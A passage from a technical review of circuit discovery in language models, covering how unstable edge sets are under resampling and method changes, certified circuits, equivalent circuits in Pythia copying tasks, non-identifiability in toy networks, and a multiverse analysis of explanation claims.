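Each of the four averages near the cutoff stays within 0.01 of its original value, but each resample still swaps one edge for another. Both new circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.6 with the original and only 0.33 with each other. Edges A and B are in all three circuits, but the index counts every edge equally. Méloux and colleagues note that a weighted measure might show a stable core even when other edges change.

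The averages move more when an edge's effect varies more between prompts. The coefficient of variation measures this variation as the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. The standard error of an average over $n$ prompts is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the coefficient is 1, an average of 0.100 over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.010, which is enough to cause every swap in the table.

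Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects in GPT-2 small by patching edges one at a time on the indirect object and greater-than tasks. The coefficient of variation was often close to 0.5 for the exact effects but often exceeded 1 for EAP's estimates of them. At those values, an EAP average is at least twice as uncertain relative to its mean and needs at least four times as many prompts to reach the same relative precision. Exact measurement required too much compute for the larger models.

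### A hundred resamples

The main experiment used EAP-IG to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the indirect object task, the greater-than task, and subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun.

A bootstrap sample is a new dataset made by drawing prompts at random from the original and putting each one back before the next draw. A sample the same size as the original repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the original ones. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 such samples and reran the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts, except for the agreement prompts, which are too simple to paraphrase. They reported both the Jaccard index and circuit error, the share of prompts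 on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The averages hide large differences between tasks and models:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap: overlap | Bootstrap: error | New data: overlap | New data: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
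| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

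The paraphrase average leaves out agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. On the five combinations of task and model that all three tests cover, the overlaps average about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues infer that individual edges vary with sampling noise, while the general mechanism stays the same when the prompts change. The gap is still puzzling, because a bootstrap sample imitates a fresh sample from the same source and should give a similar overlap. On the indirect object task in Llama, the error also falls from 0.66 to 0.15 with new data. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain that drop, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way, such as dataset size or circuit size.

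### Changing the method

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and compared seven versions of the search method. The versions differed in how they estimated effects, whether they combined those effects by sum or median, and whether they ablated with corrupted or average values. For each task, the researchers took the most typical of the seven circuits as a reference.

Some overlaps with the reference were below 0.1. On the greater-than task in Llama Instruct, one version scored 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so they must have shared three. On the indirect object task, a version that averages the gradient at just the clean and corrupted prompts scored 0.071. Those circuits had nine and six edges, so they must have shared one.

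Two methods can have a low Jaccard index because they disagree about which edges are important or only because they disagree about how many to include, and the index doesn't distinguish between the two. On the indirect object task in the base Llama model, that same two-point version scored only 0.016 against the reference. But it returned 448 edges and the reference had seven, and the index would be 0.016 if the larger circuit contained all seven.

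When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the circuits also changed with the amount of noise. When they varied several choices at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits contained 464 different edges, but only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies the choices together on a larger scale and reports that, at a fixed size, discovered circuits are still more stable than random ones.

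### Disagreement among poor circuits

Instability is a more serious problem when the circuits reproduce the behaviour, because two circuits with different edges are then competing explanations of it. If neither circuit reproduces the behaviour, the instability may only show that the search failed both times.

Many of the Llama circuits fail. On the indirect object task in Llama Instruct, the seven versions returned between 3 and 12 edges, with errors from 0.69 to 0.82, while the circuits that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 small had several hundred edges. Adding edges didn't fix the problem, since the 448-edge circuit in the base model still had an error of 0.59.

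The errors are also suspiciously similar across versions that ablate with corrupted values. Five of the seven versions do this, and their indirect object circuits in Llama Instruct all have an error of 0.69, although some share few edges. The two versions that ablate with averages have errors of 0.72 and 0.82. One would expect this if the few edges in each circuit barely affected the output and the ablation determined nearly all of it. On the greater-than task, the same five versions all have an error of 0.20.

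GPT-2 small scores better on the indirect object task under the bootstrap, with an overlap of 0.67 and an error of 0.11, but its errors also hardly depend on which circuit is found. The five versions of the search that use corrupted values found between 5 and 20 edges, and all had errors of 0.10 or 0.11. The perfect overlap on the agreement task is even weaker evidence, because that circuit is a single edge. Another version of the search found 21 edges that did not include it, with about the same error.

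However, a circuit with higher error can be more stable. The Llama agreement circuits have errors of 0.75 or more but overlap more than the greater-than circuits, whose errors are about 0.2. So the results are good evidence that EAP-IG with common settings often returns different edges from similar data, but much weaker evidence about how stable a circuit would be if it reproduced the behaviour closely.

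### Instability and non-identifiability

Méloux and colleagues separate instability from a deeper problem, non-identifiability. A circuit is non-identifiable if no amount of data could single it out, because several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well. Instability is the observed fact that circuits change between runs. It is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since more prompts or better estimates might remove some of the variation. (A later section takes up circuits that have different edges but the same behaviour.)

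For GPT-2 small, the bootstrap overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters, as they would if the search switched between a few distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues point out that a handful of edges near the cutoff could produce the same clusters.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size have an index of 0.8 when they share about 89% of their edges. Only one of the eight combinations in the table above, the single-edge circuit, meets this standard. The threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet, because swapping one edge lowers the index to 0.90 in a 20-edge circuit but to 0.50 in a three-edge one.

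Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, showed that better estimates do remove some of the instability. EAP-IG multiplies its averaged gradient by the total change in an activation $a$. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step between the corrupted and clean inputs by the change during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k} \left(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\right)$$

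Here $M$ is the output metric and $K$ is the number of steps. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 entirely in the first of two steps, and the gradient is 2 in that step and 0 in the next. The edge contributes 2 to the output, and CEAP gives this value. EAP-IG gives 1 because it averages the gradients before multiplying by the total change in activation.

Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between prompts to the model itself.

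### Different prompts, different circuits

If a model handles some prompts one way and the rest another way, a search that averages over all of them measures a mixture of the two. An edge that has the same effect on 80% of prompts and none on the other 20% has a coefficient of variation of 0.5, even with perfect measurement. So the spread that Méloux and colleagues found in exact effects could come from real differences between prompts.

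Wu and colleagues looked for such differences by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. They chose a circuit size at which the average faithfulness score was within 0.2 of perfect, so these circuits reproduce much of the behaviour. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. This is better evidence of real variation than the disagreement among the Llama circuits.

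This result seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. But Wu and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually averaged over prompts from several templates, which can give a similar mixture each time and hide differences between the templates. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, but researchers would not know in advance which prompts belong to a task.

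*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result, using a method that needs no corrupted prompts. The method starts with the heads that contribute to the right answer. For each head, it removes signals from earlier components, most important first, until the head stops attending to the word it was attending to. A signal is one component's output along a single direction that the head reads. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the procedure for the heads further back.

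They built 3,000 indirect object prompts from 15 wordings and two name orders, traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, and grouped the circuits by their Jaccard indices. The groups differed between models:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary") and not by wording.
- In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups that mostly followed the wording.
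- In Gemma-2 2B, neither the name order nor the wording accounted for the groups well.

In GPT-2 small, one name mover head receives very different signals depending on the order of the two names. When the correct name comes second, as Mary does in "John and Mary", earlier heads mark it with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. A language model wrote these labels, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

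Comparing individual signals gave the sharpest groups, while comparing whole components gave less distinct ones. GPT-2 small therefore seems to reuse many of the same heads for both name orders but send different information between those heads. Defining the circuit as a set of heads might give a fairly stable boundary, while defining it as a set of signals gives two circuits. The method tests only whether the signals explain where each head attends, not whether the circuit can do the task alone.

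### Consistency as a property of the model

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats variation in a model's circuit as information about the model. Someone who understands addition uses the same procedure whichever number comes first. Similarly, if a model's circuit changes between two versions of a problem that call for the same procedure, the model may not have learned a general rule.

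Sun avoids the cutoff problem by keeping the scores of all edges and comparing two sets of scores by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly they rank the edges. Sun first tested addition in Gemma-2 2B with numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. When Sun linked combinations with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number. Reversing the lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%.

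The number of groups still depends on the correlation threshold, and at 0.4 all 64 combinations fall into one group. Spearman correlation also weights every rank equally, so the many unimportant edges among Gemma's 79,000 can outweigh the few that matter.

A changing circuit isn't always a bad sign. Sun also tested Microsoft's phi-1.5 on Boolean expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" doesn't change its value, but the model used different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40%. Parentheses can change the value of expressions that also contain "and", so a model should process them differently. Phi-1.5 used different circuits for these expressions too, and its performance was more stable.

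The last test comes closest to the bootstrap. Sun split a set of true-or-false statements about sport at random into five parts and compared the scores from each part in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The scores agreed significantly more when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Random parts don't differ systematically in content, so the test in a sense measures the variance of the scores, as Sun acknowledges. It cannot show whether the models became more consistent or the scores became less noisy.

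The addition and Boolean results are correlations from one model each. Different edges may also perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports pairs of circuits with a Jaccard index as low as 0.37 that produce equivalent outputs, and recommends testing whether circuits work on each other's prompts before concluding that they do different things.

### Certifying the stable edges

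Another response is to keep only the edges that survive changes in the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a procedure that works with any search method:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability $p$, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions, and count how often the search selects each edge.
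3. Keep an edge if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of runs, and rule it out if the search omits it in more than that share. Otherwise make no decision, and leave the edge out of the circuit.

A statistical test allows for the fact that 1,000 runs only estimate the true shares. The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ added, removed or replaced prompts, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

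If someone replaces $r$ prompts, the random deletions remove all the replacements with probability $p^r$, and the search then runs on the same data as it would have before. The replacements can therefore shift an edge's share of the vote by at most $1 - p^r$. With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, the formula gives $r = 9$. Nine replacements can shift the share by at most 0.37, so an edge that had more than 90% of the vote still has more than 53%.

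So the edge keeps its majority, but 53% would be too low to certify it again at a 90% threshold. Anani and colleagues state the theorem as if the certified decision itself could not change, but they prove only that the majority stays the same.

The only language model they tested was GPT-2 small; the other models classify images. They searched for circuits with EAP-IG and looked for the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy. Certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified circuits were smaller. They contained 12.9% of the model's edges versus 30% for ordinary circuits on the indirect object task, and 1% versus 4% on the greater-than task. On a harder indirect object task with added distractions, certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary circuits and 79% for the full model.

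The certificates for GPT-2 small cover between 8 and 59 changes to a dataset of 100 prompts. The larger numbers require deleting 99% of the prompts, which leaves one per run on average. About 37% of runs would have no prompts, so no edge could get 90% of the votes unless the search selected it even from an empty dataset. Those certificates therefore depend on how the procedure handles runs without data. The indirect object certificate for nine changes avoids this problem because it requires deleting only 95% of the prompts, which leaves very few runs empty.

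Certification could also discard parts of the circuit that the model uses. If GPT-2 small needs an edge for only one name order, the edge may get too few votes to be kept. The certified circuit would then contain only the edges that the model needs for both orders.

The guarantee applies only to changes in the dataset, so a different ablation, metric or search method could still produce a different circuit. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies a similar idea to the pruning threshold, without a formal guarantee. It prunes the attribution graph for a single prompt at several threshold settings and keeps only the edges that survive all of them. In Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this left about one-fortieth of the edges that survived at least one setting. Patching the features in this core from another prompt moved the output towards that prompt's answer 57% as much as patching all the features that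 survived at least one setting. Patching the same number of randomly chosen features moved it 20% as much.

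## Copying circuits in Pythia: different edges, same behaviour

Many of the unstable circuits in the previous section reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, so it was hard to tell whether the model had several working circuits or the search had failed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues studied circuits that mostly work. In the largest model they tested, circuits for the same task differed in almost half their edges but still performed nearly as well on each other's prompts.

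### The task and the 75 circuits

The task is to copy a word. Each prompt contains five arbitrary words, a target word, ten more arbitrary words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target, because it followed those five words the first time. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with other random words, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

Because the words have no meaning together, researchers can vary how common they are without changing the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, counted how often each token occurs in that data, and defined four frequency bands. A word in the middle of the rarest band occurs about 2.4 times per million tokens, and one in the middle of the most common band about 100 times. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from one band, and the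 bands have matching word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, mixes words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

For each of the five conditions, they generated three datasets and ran ACDC on each in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They chose one pruning threshold per model using only the control condition, so differences between bands cannot be due to the threshold.

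The four larger models copy the right word at least 92.9% of the time. Their circuits keep at least 80% of that accuracy with roughly 3 to 12% of the edges. After any one of the 75 circuits is removed, the model gets at most one prompt in 225 right. Pythia-70M is a weaker test case because it copies the right word on only 30 to 67% of prompts, depending on the band.

### Overlap and transfer between bands

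If Pythia used different circuits for rare and common words, two circuits from the same band should overlap much more than two from different bands. Each circuit should also do worse on prompts from other bands. The averages are:

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
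| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The difference in overlap is statistically reliable in every model but never exceeds 0.032. The values for Pythia-1.4B mean that two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges if they come from the same frequency band and 54% if they come from different bands. Most of the variation therefore comes from drawing new data, not from word frequency.

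In Pythia-1.4B, only 27% of edges appeared in all five conditions, and the circuits for the rarest words were about a quarter larger than those for the most common. Of the edges that appeared in only one condition, about 90% also appeared in only one of the three extractions, and about 1% appeared in all three. Someone who extracted only one circuit per condition could easily mistake these unstable edges for extra machinery for rare words.

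Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". To measure it, they start from the edges that all five conditions share, add the edges specific to one band, and compare how much accuracy rises on that band and on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rises by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency is 81%, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges raises accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

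They define band-specific edges as those found in just one condition, but their numbers fit a broader set. In every model, adding the edges to the shared set raises accuracy to that of the full circuit, both on the circuit's own band and on the others. The test therefore seems to have added all of the circuit's edges outside the shared set, including those that two, three or four conditions had in common. If so, it is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of edges unique to one band.

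Transfer between bands was also asymmetric, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That fits, since the rare-word circuits did slightly better on common words than the common-word circuits did (92% against about 91%). But their lead was larger on rare words (about 83% against 72%), so their extra edges seem to matter more for rare words.

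A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 also remained on the circuit's own band in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think resample ablation causes it, because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced the accuracy of the three largest models' circuits almost to nothing, which left little to compare. Under mean ablation the advantage was not statistically significant, but it was larger in those three models, at about 0.05 to 0.07, so a small amount of real specialisation is still possible.

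### The edges that most bands share

The strict core contains only the edges that all five conditions select. It reaches 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Keeping instead the edges in a band's circuit that at least three of the five conditions select recovers at least 99% of the lost accuracy in every model above 70M.

Interchangeable connections, like those in the OR gate example, can explain why the strict core does so badly. If different searches keep different connections, the strict core contains neither. The certification method in the previous section requires near-unanimous votes, so it may exclude such connections too. The majority rule doesn't produce one fixed circuit either. In Pythia-1.4B, the majority sets for different bands have a mean Jaccard index of 0.66.

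The strict core contains the expected heads but lacks many of the connections they need. Copying relies on previous token heads and induction heads, two types that also appear in the indirect object circuit. In this task, the induction heads attend to the word that followed the current word when it last appeared, which is the answer. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend to the answer in this way are in the strict core.

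### Scoring components and scoring edges

The test determines whether those missing connections affect the score. Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, and ACDC keeps only the edge A→B. In edge-level scoring, B receives A's current output, while C and D receive A's output from the corrupted prompt. In source-level scoring, all three receive the current output because A is the source of at least one selected edge, so this test restores A→C and A→D, which ACDC had removed.

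The two methods give very different scores for the strict core:

| Model | Edge-level accuracy | Source-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.295 | 0.513 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.618 | 0.954 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.514 | 0.989 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.417 | 0.991 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.124 | 0.974 |

The largest gap, 0.85, is in Pythia-1.4B and applies to the strict core, an incomplete circuit. The full circuits in that model already score 0.88 at edge level, so source-level scoring could add at most 0.12. Source-level scoring can make a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

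Two circuits with no edges in common get the same source-level score if their edges start at the same components. A high source-level score can therefore support a claim about which components matter, but not about which edges belong in the circuit. However, scoring whole components doesn't always give a circuit a higher score. The indirect object circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads.

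### Interchange interventions

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full model without using any circuit. Suppose one prompt consists of common words and has the target "water", and another consists of rare words and has the target "gravel". The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the common-word prompt and store the residual stream at the last position after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the rare-word prompt, but insert the stored values at the same position and layer.
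3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model now outputs "water".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap works. In the four larger models, it was at least 0.94 for every combination of bands. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.004 between pairs from the same band and pairs from different bands. The swap never worked in the first three layers, so the result depends on where the researchers intervene.

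The main comparison is less informative than it sounds because it uses the layer where the swap worked best. In the three smallest models, that is the last layer. Only the conversion to logits follows, so inserting the whole residual stream there must produce the first prompt's answer, however the model arrived at it. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, only two layers remain after the swap. The test shows that finished answers have the same format for rare and common words, but it reveals little about the steps that lead to them.

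The logit lens, which converts the residual stream to logits after each layer as if the model ended there, did show a difference. Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, settles on rare words about seven layers later than on common ones. The extracted circuits show a similar delay, and its cause is unknown. A delay doesn't require a separate mechanism, but it does mean that word frequency affects the computation in a way that a list of edges doesn't capture.

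### Two further tasks

To check that their methods could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that using the table relied on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

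This control is easier than the case of interest because the two rules require different answers, so a circuit for one cannot succeed at the other. Two mechanisms that give the same answer would be harder to tell apart. For example, if Pythia copied rare words in one way and common words in another, but either method could handle any word, the circuits would still pass each other's tests. Transfer tests measure what a circuit can do on its own, but the full model may use a different mechanism.

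The researchers also repeated the overlap and transfer tests on subject–verb agreement. A typical prompt is "The curtains near the scaffold", which should continue with "are". The 75 new circuits kept about 90 to 94% of each model's accuracy on average, and transfer efficiency was 94 to 99%. As before, keeping only the edges that most conditions shared recovered nearly all of the accuracy. In Pythia-410M, circuits from different bands overlapped slightly more than circuits from the same band. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger this time, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

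These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, who found nearly separate circuits for two groups of agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. They varied the sentence template, while the Pythia experiment varied only the nouns.

### Every explanation of a toy network

Pythia has too many possible circuits to check them all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to check every one. Several of the same researchers later ran the resampling experiments described in the previous section.

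They apply non-identifiability, which the previous section introduced for circuits, to whole explanations. An explanation states both an algorithm and where in the network it runs. It is non-identifiable if the criteria also accept an incompatible explanation. Two explanations are incompatible if they account for the same behaviour in the same terms but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

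Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

Méloux and colleagues enumerated the network's subgraphs and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as true, and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Both interpretations fit, and such choices multiply across a circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

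They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They used interchange interventions to check each match. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to place one or the other in the network.

The count of 85 includes circuits that are not minimal, so some may be smaller circuits with unnecessary connections added. Choosing the simplest explanation would remove those, but Méloux and colleagues report that this criterion didn't narrow the explanations to one in their experiments.

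As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

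*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at ICLR 2026, examines when equivalent circuits arise, again in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers produced significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor, and simpler tasks led to more redundant circuits.

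### From different edges to different mechanisms

A difference in edges alone is not evidence of a different mechanism. A few clear counterexamples are enough to show that the inference is unsafe, and the copying experiment found them in four models. The circuits in these models do most of the task and still work when the researchers exchange the prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues don't make the broader claim that differences between circuits usually mean nothing, which would need much more evidence. Their experiment covers one model family and mainly one search method, and it varies only word frequency. Copying is also a simple task, and the toy networks suggest that equivalent circuits are most common for simple tasks in large networks. More complex tasks may have fewer equivalent circuits.

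The evidence that all these circuits share one mechanism is weaker. In the XOR network, two different algorithms passed the same causal tests, so two Pythia circuits that pass the same tests could still use different algorithms. The best evidence for a common mechanism is that the same induction heads appear in every condition. But the circuits don't always succeed and fail on the same prompts, which the next section examines.

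It is also unclear how much of the variation comes from the model itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between an unstable search, several subgraphs that pass the tests equally well, and a model that contains several independent routes. They have direct evidence for the first two. Testing for independent routes would require ablating several circuits together. Removing any one circuit almost eliminated copying, so there is probably no second complete route outside it.

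Whether non-identifiability matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that any explanation that works may be enough for predicting or controlling a model. Finding out which algorithm the model runs requires stricter criteria, such as a causal justification for every component left out.

For comparisons between conditions, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends transfer tests, edge-level scoring and at least three extractions. Franco and colleagues did not run transfer tests on the groups of circuits they found in the indirect object task, so those groups may be less distinct than they look. But a transfer test that only switches whole edges on or off would miss the different signals that Franco and colleagues found reaching the same head.

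## One task analysed in 15,840 ways

The experiments described so far varied one or a few of the analyst's choices at a time. Ajay Pravin Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) varies seven in combination, on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would write the same explanation if they studied the same model with the same software but chose different reasonable settings.

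### Multiverse analysis

The method comes from psychology. Steegen and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that raw data rarely lead to a single dataset, because researchers must decide whom to exclude and how to sort answers into categories. Several options are often equally reasonable. A multiverse analysis runs the same test on every dataset those options could produce.

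Steegen and colleagues used the example of a study of 275 women, which had reported that fertility affects religiosity in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The dataset depended on five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether women who are dating count as single. Only seven of 120 consistent combinations gave a significant result. In a follow-up study with 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations did. Steegen and colleagues advise researchers to "deflate" such a multiverse by removing the reasons for the choices, for instance by rewriting an ambiguous question about relationships.

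Results often depend on the analyst in other fields too. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts retest it on the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance.

### The grid

Mahale took every option from published software and registered the analysis plan before the main run. All the searches use gradient methods from the EAP family, in a library that Miller and colleagues released. The seven choices are:

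- the search objective, which determines how the edges are scored
- the ablation
- the kind of corrupted prompt
- the metric for judging the circuit
- the threshold that decides its size
- which of two prompt variants to use
- the random seed that selects the prompts

Five of the seven ablations use corrupted prompts, which come in four kinds, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ablation settings. Six search objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds bring the number of searches to 1,320. Four metrics and three thresholds give 12 versions of each search, for a total of 15,840 specifications. A seventh search objective crashed every time because of a bug in the library, and Mahale excluded it rather than repair the software under test.

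In 8,279 specifications (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced circuits of between 10 and 10,000 edges.

### From a circuit to a written claim

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The wording doesn't mention circuits, but Mahale, an independent researcher, considers them an obvious source of evidence of that logic. Mahale has also built a toolkit meant to let companies run circuit audits under the Act.

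A fixed program turns each circuit into a short claim for the person overseeing the system. Each claim gives the layers that dominate (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible claims. One is that the behaviour is distributed over many components, mainly in early layers. The claims also come in coarser and finer versions. A separate set, for people affected by the system's decisions, starts with the part of the prompt that matters most.

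The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different claims. If $N$ specifications produce a claim and $n_c$ of them produce claim $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts study a model. Five conclude that the behaviour is in early layers, four say late and one says middle. Of the 45 possible pairs of analysts, ten agree on "early" and six on "late". The other 29 disagree, so the flip rate is 29/45, or 64%. With nine claims, the rate could reach about 89% if the specifications were spread evenly over them.

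Mahale also proposes that regulators treat a claim as fit to file if at least 80, 90 or 95% of specifications produce it, depending on how strict the regulator is. In the example, only 50% of specifications produce the most common claim, so it fails at every level.

### The main results

The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. For the same behaviour, the most common claim was a distributed circuit in early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%). No version of the claims met even the 80% standard. The coarsest version for affected people has only two possible values, yet it still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

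Mahale then asked how much disagreement would remain if everyone made the same choice on one point:

| Choice made the same for everyone | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The metric matters most, but most pairs still conflict even when they share it. The table fixes only one choice at a time, so it may understate what standards could achieve. The combination of ablation and corrupted prompt accounts for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), so fixing both together could do much more than fixing either alone. A benchmark such as MIB fixes both, along with the metric.

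The 59.4% figure also depends heavily on one metric. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does, produced a circuit in all but 13 of its 3,960 specifications. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, produced no circuit in 78% of its specifications, compared with 68% for logit difference and 63% for KL divergence. Comprehensiveness therefore supplies 52% of the surviving circuits and about 77% of the pairs that share a metric. Analysts who all used logit difference, the usual metric for this task, might agree more or less often than 59.4% suggests.

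### Circuit size behind the disagreement

The median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its edges, but differences in size make a low figure almost inevitable. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one, for example, can share at most 0.1% of their edges. Given how many circuits Mahale found at each size, the median could not have been above 5% whatever edges the searches had chosen.

Pairs of circuits of the same size, about a fifth of all pairs, provide better evidence of real disagreement. Given the sizes in the grid, only these pairs can have an index above 0.8. Just 1% of all pairs do, or roughly one in twenty of the same-size pairs.

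Circuit size also explains much of the conflict between early and late layers. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges produced the same claim. Judging from the counts, it must be the early-layer claim, and these circuits make up 87% of those that produced it. They contain 15% or 31% of the model's edges, far more than the 1 to 2% that Hanna and colleagues needed. Random sets of 1,000 edges or more touch all 156 components and also always produce a single claim, so the large circuits' agreement isn't evidence of a shared finding.

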